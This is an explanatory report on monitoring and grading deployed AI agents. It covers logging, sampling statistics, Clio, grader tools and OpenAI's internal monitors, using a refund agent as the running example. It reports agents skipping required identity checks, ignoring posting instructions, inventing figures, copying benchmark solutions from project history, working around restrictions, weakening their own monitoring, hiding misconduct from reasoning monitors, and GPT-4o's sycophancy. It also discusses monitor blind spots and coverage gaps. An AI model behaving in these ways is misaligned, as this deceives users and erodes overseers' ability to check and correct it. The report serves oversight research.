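*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a version tag and a fingerprint of the model's weights, so those labels cannot tell the two apart. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends IDs that distinguish otherwise identical sub-agents, along with a log of the whole chain of actions and handovers. The AIUC-1 standard makes such a log mandatory.

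An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Chan and colleagues give four conditions: nobody altered the ID in transit, the claimed author wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presented it, and the recipient trusts the author. A digital signature can establish who wrote the ID, but it does not stop someone from copying a valid ID onto another agent's requests, so something must also tie the ID to each output.

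*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal agent IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. An ID may also expose the user's identity or private instructions, so different recipients may need to see different parts of it. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and thought services should still admit agents without an ID. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether ID schemes would be effective or practical at scale.

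### Who can see what

Even with good identifiers, no single company holds the whole record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how what each party can see depends on whether it runs the agent, supplies its tools or rents out the computers it runs on. For the refund agent, the record would be divided roughly as follows.

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
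|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Messages, instructions, tool calls and results, later complaints | Changes inside the model, events inside the payment company |
| Model developer | Each request, the context sent with it, and the model's response | Which requests belong to one case, whether staff review the refund, whether the case is a test |
| Harness supplier | Every span if it hosts the harness, perhaps none if the retailer does | Disputes that reach the retailer weeks later |
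| Payment company | The account, the amount, the time of the request | The customer's complaint and the agent's reason for paying |
| Computing provider | How much computing the service uses | What the agent is doing, unless the tenant shares it |
| Customer | Her own messages and the replies | Every tool call, and possibly that she is dealing with an agent |

The retailer can best spot the missing identity check, but only if it chose to keep the records. The payment company can more easily notice one bank card receiving refunds from six shops. Neither can see the other's pattern unless they share data. If a company runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the model's developer can't see what the agent does.

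### The cost of keeping everything

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank whose agents handle new clients. It gives no figure for the cost of logging, and storage is probably cheap for a simple agent. If a refund trace runs to 20,000 tokens at about four characters each, 100,000 cases a month take up about 8 gigabytes. Coding agents that run for hours produce far more data, particularly if each model span stores the whole conversation again. Examining the records costs more than storing them, whether people or another model do it.

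Sampling reduces that expense. If the retailer examines one trace in a hundred, it reads 1,000 a month. A fault that affects 200 cases a month would appear in the sample about twice on average, with a 13% chance of not appearing at all. A fault that affects ten cases a month would be missed in about nine months out of ten. Random sampling therefore works well for learning about common faults but usually misses rare ones.

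Srikumar and Nguyen recommend combining sampling with heavier monitoring of risky uses. They complain that companies now decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. Their best example is Anthropic's filters for forbidden model outputs, which once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and expensive analysis only on the small flagged share.

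The retailer could do something similar by keeping every trace that contains an error or a refund above £50, plus one in a hundred of the rest. The harness would have to hold each trace until the run ends before deciding whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry lists a few facts that should be available when a span starts so that software can make this decision then, including the type of operation and the model requested, but nobody knows at that point that the identity check will time out.

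### Privacy and retention

The refund agent's traces are sensitive, but those of a personal assistant that reads email and books doctors' appointments would include many details of its owner's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that information about such agents may also be information about their users, which companies or governments could abuse for surveillance.

Some checks need no stored record. For example, a filter can block any refund above the agent's limit without saving anything. This works for clear rules written in advance, but without a record, nobody can look back for faults they had not thought of.

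Another answer is to keep records only briefly. In 2024 Google's "no-logging" terms for some business customers allowed it to hold logs for 72 hours. But a dispute over the kettle may arise six weeks later, and Chan and colleagues note that slow-building harms may require keeping logs after the agent is retired. Subject to any legal minimum, the retailer might delete message text after 90 days and keep times, tool names and amounts for longer.

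Access can also vary by need. A product manager may need only monthly totals, while an investigator needs the identifiable trace of one disputed refund and can request only that trace. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the detail and number of records to what the purpose requires, perhaps with an outside adjudicator for sensitive requests.

### Clio: patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study millions of conversations without having staff read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the process works as follows:

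1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and has instructions to leave out private details. The kettle conversation might become "customer seeks refund for damaged kitchen appliance". Plain facts such as the number of turns need no model.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
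3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, so that an analyst can go from "customer service" to "refunds for goods damaged in delivery".

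Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. In their example, processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Long agent traces would cost more.

Clio omits detail by design. If the identity check failed in twelve conversations and the minimum group size were fifty, Clio would drop that group. Those conversations might not even form their own group, because grouping by the user's task would put them with thousands of ordinary refunds. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It also analyses only conversations, not their effects in the world.

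When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. In one case, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, so Anthropic removed them.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) also found that layered privacy protections of this sort can leak private facts, in tests with synthetic medical chats on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was and said it was exploring further safeguards. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from results that Anthropic planned to publish. They failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix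 to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide still more of the rare cases.

### What usage records have shown

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is the fullest example of what a developer can learn from such records. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it makes the harness, but it cannot do this for its customers' agents.

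The study measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat after mid-January 2026, around the time the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. That seems reasonable, although the rise would also be smooth if people adopted each new model gradually.

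Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch and step in when something goes wrong. The records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the heaviest users may have differed from casual users from the beginning. The analysis covered people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day.

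The study estimated that 0.8% of customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% involved a person in some way. Claude labelled the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is an upper limit. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, where their involvement might matter more, compared with 87% on the simplest. Because the study sampled individual calls, an agent that edits files 200 times counts for far more than one that pays a single refund.

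Anthropic's turn lengths measure how long an agent works, while METR's time horizons measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If an agent finishes such a task in 20 minutes, it is still a five-hour task in METR's measure but a 20-minute turn in Anthropic's. Anthropic has a service that generates text 2.5 times faster, which would shorten the turn without changing the task's difficulty. METR also tests models without people interrupting them, whereas questions and interruptions end a turn in Claude Code.

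Anthropic nevertheless concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The gap between 42 minutes and five hours cannot support that conclusion, for the reasons above. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide somewhat better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are unusual users because their company makes the tool.

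The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its findings on supervision come from software work, where a person can often check a result by running it. Anthropic chose the questions and used its own model to assign the labels, and privacy rules kept even its researchers from inspecting the underlying data. The company also has a commercial interest in its recommendation that governments not require a person to approve every action. These limitations don't make the figures wrong, but outsiders could not check them.

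### Later studies

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It measures who made the decisions rather than how long turns took. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred.

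This study partly checked its labels against automatic records, which showed that code had changed in over 90% of the sessions a model had labelled as creating or changing code. Success was harder to confirm. Under a stricter measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, saved work that matched the task or the user's explicit confirmation, 15% of sessions with apparent novices succeeded, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. It also left out sessions that ran without a person present, where monitoring can't rely on a user's corrections, and it says these sessions are a substantial share of activity.

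*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported the first results from studies designed by outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people handing over consequential work, such as legal or financial questions. METR's work on Claude Code is unfinished, but its early results suggest that newer models save users more time than older ones.

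The groups saw only categories and percentages, so a badly worded question could mislead them without anyone noticing. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to offer a "nothing notable" answer. It withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected this kind of wording error. The groups had tested their questions on a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

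## Judging recorded behaviour and estimating how often failures occur

The kettle trace shows that the identity check timed out, but it does not label the refund a mistake. Someone has to decide which traces contain failures, and then estimate how common those failures are among the unexamined traces. Identifying failures can be difficult with agents. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same request may have several acceptable results, and that many failures are visible only in the steps the agent took.

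### Review in stages

Companies usually start by checking all traffic with a method that uses little compute. A language-model grader then examines what the check flags, and people review a sample. For the refund agent, this might work as follows.

| Stage | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap check on every case | A program looks for refunds above the limit or without a successful identity check | Faults nobody wrote a rule for, such as talking a customer out of a valid refund |
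| Model grader on flagged cases | A model reads the trace and judges whether the policy supports the refund | Anything the cheap check passed, and behaviour outside the grader's instructions |
| Human review of a sample | Staff read some flagged cases and some random ones | Rare faults outside the sample, and faults that look reasonable on the page |

The main reason for using stages is to reduce computing overhead, which fell from about 23% to about 1% for Anthropic's output filters. The total overhead is that of the light check plus that of the full analysis multiplied by the share of traffic flagged. If the light check flagged 2% of traffic and the full analysis still had an overhead of 23%, the full analysis would add less than half a percentage point to the total. For the retailer, human time is a bigger expense than computing.

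The disadvantage is that each stage can miss some faults. If the initial check, the grader and the human reviewer each catch 90% of the faulty cases that reach them, only 73% of faulty cases are confirmed as failures. The early stages therefore need to flag doubtful cases too, and leave later stages to remove the false alarms.

OpenAI described a system of this kind on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, it starts with probes, which are lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares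 the conversation with network logs and other outside records before alerting a person. This comparison can reveal faults that the trace doesn't show. For example, if a refund tool reports success but the payment company rejects the payment an hour later, the trace will still show a successful refund.

OpenAI also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Without a random sample like this, nobody would review the cases that the first check cleared or know how many faults it missed.

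### Grading against the agent's own instructions

Three recent studies graded recorded behaviour in different ways. All three used benchmark runs, so their results may not apply to real customers.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to extract rules from an agent's own instructions and tool descriptions. For one airline agent, it produced 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also predicts the tool calls each request should need. A model then compares the trace with each set of rules and gives a score out of 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any critical check.

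Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a model plays the customer. In one case, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two duplicates. The agent cancelled the right ones, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 because the agent had sent text and a tool call in the same message, remarked that the new itinerary made more sense, and never checked that the cancellations had gone through. Of these faults, most airlines would probably care only about the missing check.

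Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Most of the violations in Claude's traces were minor, as 449 of the 723 were messages that combined text with a tool call. More seriously, OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times before changing an account, much like the agent in the kettle case. Yet o4-mini had the best average score for following the workflow, 80.6 compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. A retailer choosing by that average would have picked the only model that skipped identity checks, so counts of particular violations are more useful for choosing a model. All three models are now old, so the counts are of little use for judging current agents.

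AgentPex was worse at detecting runs that ended with the wrong result. At one threshold, its score for the rules on written output flagged 48% of them. A randomly chosen failed run scored lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the tool can't replace a hand-written answer key, because a wrong database entry may leave no sign in the conversation.

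This method also depends on the quality of the instructions. If the retailer never wrote that the identity check must succeed before a refund, AgentPex cannot extract that rule. Instructions can also conflict. In July 2026, OpenAI described an agent that was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but published them on GitHub because a public benchmark's instructions asked for that. A grader that took its rules only from the benchmark would have approved the GitHub post.

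Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. AgentPex made about nine model calls per trace, which cost an estimated $0.019 in total, so grading all 100,000 monthly cases would cost the retailer about $1,900. But grading each trace took 139 seconds, which is too slow to stop a refund.

### Grading step by step

A developer who wants to fix a fault also needs to know which step caused it. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each span separately. It scored model calls from 1 to 5 on how well they followed instructions and how sound their reasoning was, and tool calls on how well they did what the agent needed. Other checks covered the whole run, including whether the agent kept to its plan or repeated calls needlessly.

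One trace shows why it helps to check both single steps and the whole run. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. Human annotators had marked four faults: the invented figures, a badly formed tool call, a poor search and wasteful repetition. The checks on single steps found only the first two, while the checks on the whole run found everything except the badly formed call. The grader's written explanations were less convincing than its scores. For example, one low score appeared beside praise for the agent having "responsibly provided approximate values".

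The full test used TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which annotators had marked 841 errors. The annotators had marked 82% of the steps that the framework flagged in general-assistant tasks and 86% of those it flagged in coding tasks. When the same model, GPT-5.4, read each trace in one go, the figures were only 29% and 7%, and 23% of the coding traces were too long for it to read.

Madvil and colleagues call this measure localisation accuracy. It is the share of flagged steps that were flagged correctly, so a grader could score very well by flagging one obvious error per trace and missing the rest. A separate measure of how well the grader named the kinds of error, which does penalise missed ones, improved much less. It rose from 0.43 to 0.55 on general tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 on coding, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers all work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. The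 comparison still makes a good case for judging long traces in pieces, because both arrangements used the same model.

Judging many steps also creates more chances for false alarms. By default, the framework fails a run if any step fails. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would wrongly fail about 8% of sound eight-step runs and about 40% of sound fifty-step runs. The framework offers other settings, such as failing a run only when a certain proportion of its steps fail. Madvil and colleagues say combining minor and serious faults into one verdict remains an open problem.

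### Searching without a list of faults

A grader may overlook a fault that nobody has described to it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent found the official fix in a project's history, which defeats the purpose of the test. The model classified the action as routine, and identified the problem only after it was given a report describing it.

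Their tool, Hodoscope, looks instead for actions that are unusually common in one group of runs. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, without details of the particular project.
2. Software converts the summaries into numbers and places them on a two-dimensional map, so that similar actions are close together.
3. For each area of the map, the tool calculates how densely one group's actions fall there and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
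4. A person looks at examples from the areas where the difference is largest and decides whether they are a problem.

Zhong and colleagues applied it to more than 63,000 actions from three sets of benchmark runs. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its designers have removed, one model stood out for using the project's history to copy the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only sixteen tasks. Each of the smaller falls may therefore reflect just two tasks and be partly due to chance.

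Hodoscope's ranking also reduced the number of actions to read before reaching a confirmed fault by a factor of 6 to 23. The first fault came within the first four actions on average in all three sets, compared with averages of 6, 29 and 91 actions under random sampling. These figures come from matching the rankings against fixed rules for known faults, so they don't measure how quickly a reviewer who didn't know what to look for would have recognised one. In the case studies, however, the researchers made each discovery in less than ten minutes and after at most 12 actions.

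The retailer could use Hodoscope to compare version 14 of its agent with version 13. The comparison won't reveal a fault that occurs equally often in both versions, and a fault in a handful of runs may not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope's map shows the actions agents took, so a skipped identity check would appear only as an area with slightly fewer points. A rule about the order of steps would detect that fault more easily.

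### Checking the grader

To interpret a grader's flags, the retailer needs to know its sensitivity, the share of faulty cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound cases it passes. Staff can measure both by labelling a set of traces without seeing the grader's verdicts, then comparing their labels with those verdicts.

The published checks are often much smaller than this requires. Sharma and colleagues had human reviewers examine 13 of AgentPex's flags, all from the telecom tasks, and the reviewers found no false ones. With so few cases, the true share of false flags could still be about 20%. The reviewers also saw AgentPex's verdict, which may have influenced them. They examined only two traces that AgentPex had passed, which is too few to estimate how often it misses violations.

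Human labels are not always reliable either. In one TRAIL trace, an agent made the same kind of badly formed tool call in four consecutive steps. The annotators attributed the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the other two. A grader that attributed all four errors to the model's span would have been marked wrong on two of them. Having two people label the same cases independently would at least show how often they disagree.

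Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because confirmed failures are scarce. If the retailer collects 60 failures from complaints and its grader flags 57, the observed sensitivity is 95%, but the true value could plausibly be from 86% to 99%. Complaints also over-represent failures that customers notice. Staff can add test cases with deliberate faults, such as a refund trace without its identity check, although these faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

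The retailer also has to repeat these measurements when it changes the grader. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a grader's instructions, which helped two older models but made GPT-5.4-mini, the best grader they tried, worse. With the threshold set so that 5% of honest runs raised a false alarm, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58% of cheating runs, down from 86% without the examples. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to focus on particular tricks at the expense of its broader reasoning.

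### Correcting the flagged rate

A grader's flagged rate is not the same as the true failure rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. If the retailer knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for both. Let p be the true rate and f the flagged rate. Flags come from faulty cases that the grader catches and sound cases that it wrongly flags, so

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

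Collecting the terms that contain p gives

f = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and therefore

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning that the grader does better than guessing.

Suppose that 0.1% of the retailer's 100,000 monthly cases are faulty, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

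| | Faulty cases | Sound cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.09% of cases, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 9% of its flags are correct. This happens because sound cases far outnumber faulty ones. If 5% of cases were faulty, about 83% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

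Putting the flagged rate into the formula gives (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 / 0.94, which is the true rate of 0.1%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the retailer assumed a specificity of 99.1% instead of 99%, it would get 0.00194 / 0.941, or about 0.21%, roughly double the true rate. With 98.9%, it would get a negative number. An error in the sensitivity matters much less here. If the retailer assumed a sensitivity of 85% instead of 95%, it would get 0.11%.

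Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 labelled sound cases, or 1,900 hours at three minutes each. For rare faults, the retailer would do better to have staff read all 1,094 flagged cases, which would take about 55 hours. If the staff judged correctly, they would find the 95 real faults among those cases. The retailer would then need to estimate only how many faults the grader missed.

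### When a sample contains no failures

Suppose staff also read 1,000 random cases that the grader passed and find nothing wrong. That doesn't mean the grader missed nothing. If a share p of the unflagged cases were faulty, the chance of finding none in n independent cases would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

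With 1,000 clean cases, the upper bound is about 0.3%. That allows for up to about 300 missed faults among the 98,906 unflagged cases. The retailer would know that there were at least 95 faulty cases that month and probably no more than about 390. The true number in the example is 100, but the retailer would have to read many more unflagged cases to estimate it closely. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 clean cases, which is three months of its traffic.

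The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers recognise every failure. A thousand cases from one afternoon may all involve the same promotion, so they can provide less information than a thousand spread over the month. If reviewers recognise only half the failures, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n.

### Samples that favour risky cases

It makes sense to review more of the cases where mistakes are costly, but the raw failure rate in the sample will be too high. The retailer can correct this by weighting each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection.

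Suppose 5,000 of the month's cases involve refunds above £50 and 95,000 do not. Staff review 500 of the large refunds, or one in ten, and find 20 faulty. They review 950 of the other cases, or one in a hundred, and find 2 faulty. In the reviewed sample, 22 of 1,450 cases are faulty, about 1.5%. But each faulty large refund represents 10 cases in the month's traffic, and each of the other faulty cases represents 100. The estimated total is 20 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 400 faulty cases, or 0.4% of the month's traffic.

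Half of that estimate rests on two cases. With only two failures in 950, the number of faulty cases among the 95,000 could plausibly be from about 25 to 720. Reviewing more large refunds would not narrow this range. If the retailer mainly wants an accurate overall rate, it should spend more time reviewing ordinary cases than the risks alone would suggest.

The same weighting would work for OpenAI's random 5% sample, where each confirmed failure represents about twenty in the traffic that the probes passed. The total would still leave out failures that the model reviewer missed, and no weighting can account for traffic that had no chance of being sampled.

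### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's account of how it monitors its staff's coding agents is one of the few to give figures from real work (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, March 2026). The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It assigns suspicious cases a category and severity, and people review them. OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in unusual or local set-ups.

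In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them tests by OpenAI staff. None of the real conversations triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The most common problem was that agents were too willing to work around restrictions to complete a user's task. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had goals of their own. In one case the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and changing the wording made similar incidents less frequent but did not stop them.

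The monitor raised moderate alerts in at most about one in 10,000 runs, but this rate doesn't measure how often agents misbehaved. For the highest severity, zero alerts in ten million independent runs would give an upper bound of about 0.3 per million. That bound covers only behaviour the monitor would have rated as most severe. If the monitor detects only one in ten of the most severe cases, the upper bound on how often they occur is ten times higher. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real use.

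Two other results provide some evidence on this point. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle failures. The monitor also achieved a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI said this test was easier than real use in several ways.

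Later estimates of coverage are less favourable. In October, METR estimated that the monitoring could cover only about 75 to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This doesn't directly contradict the March figure, which covered coding agents in an earlier period. But even a modest gap can matter, because if 10% of traffic goes unmonitored and fails ten times as often as the rest, it contains more than half of all failures.

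A week after METR's report, OpenAI said that its expanded monitoring system covered all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI also claimed full coverage of evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Coverage can also change without anyone intending it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two of OpenAI's agents had weakened parts of the monitoring during coding work earlier that month.

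OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from a serious incident in July, and the system raised an alert. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to that incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system detects other kinds of failure.

The monitors rely partly on the agent's written reasoning, which training could make less informative. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it there. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training run.

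OpenAI has adapted the system for some customers' use of its most capable models, but it does not routinely send the cases flagged there to its own human reviewers. Where the service supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. If the retailer's agent ran on one of these models, the retailer would need its own staff to investigate the alerts.

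## How an agent's behaviour changes after release

A failure rate that the retailer measures in March may no longer hold in June. The best-known early example is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. In one test, the models had to reason step by step and then say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

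Those figures come from the revised paper of October 2023. The first version had tested only primes, and it led to dramatic news reports, including Confino's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering...* (2023), which described a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%. Replying to that version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test could not support such a conclusion. If every number is prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. They gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task, and only the default guess had changed.

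The revised paper added composites, and its results for GPT-4 can be split by type of number.

| GPT-4 version | Primes it got right | Composites it got right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June row fits the objection well. The March row looks more like real ability, but the choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30. A model that recognised the easy cases and otherwise guessed "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

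Neither set of numbers could show whether GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in long and expensive initial training, from its response to a particular prompt, which developers regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from a change in how the model responded to one instruction. To show that the model had lost an ability, the researchers would have had to try many other prompts and find that none restored the earlier performance.

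This distinction matters less to someone who runs an agent. If a new model stops calling the identity tool before it reads an order, the retailer has a problem even if a different prompt would fix it. In the study's coding test, for example, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10% on 50 problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the newer version had added text around the code, and that the study did not check whether the code itself was correct. A person could copy out the code, but a harness that ran the whole answer would fail. The newer version improved other uses, such as a simple question-answering agent built on GPT-4, whose share of exact answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

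### Six causes of change

Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* notes that AI models stay the same unless people change them. So when an agent behaves differently, the model, the agent's surroundings or its work must have changed. The table gives one invented example of each cause for the refund agent.

| Cause | What might happen | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier updates the model, and the agent stops asking for photos of damaged goods | Returning to the old version, if the supplier still offers it |
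| Changed instructions or settings | An engineer asks for shorter replies, and the agent stops explaining why it refused a refund | Restoring the old wording |
| Fault in the serving system | A server restarts just after a payment, and the agent repeats the step and pays £38 twice | Repairing the server set-up |
| Changed tools or data | The order database starts listing prices in pence, and the agent reads £38 as £3,800 | Correcting the tool or its description |
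| Changed mix of users and tasks | After Christmas, more people return gifts and have no order number | Nothing, since the agent has not changed |
| Accumulated memory or context | In a long conversation, the agent loses the customer's request not to use her old card | Repeating the request or starting afresh |

A changed mix of work can lower the success rate even if the agent handles every kind of request as well as before. Suppose it gets 95% of ordinary cases right and 80% of gift returns. If gift returns rise from 10% to 40% of the work, overall success falls from 93.5% to 89%. Going back to the previous model would not help. A similar shift may explain why the longest Claude Code turns became shorter as the number of users doubled, though Anthropic did not isolate the cause.

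Causes can also occur together. A retailer that installs a new model often rewrites the instructions to suit it, and the release may restart the servers. If refund errors rise the next day, any of these three changes could be the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of a new model version behaving differently under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The April update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

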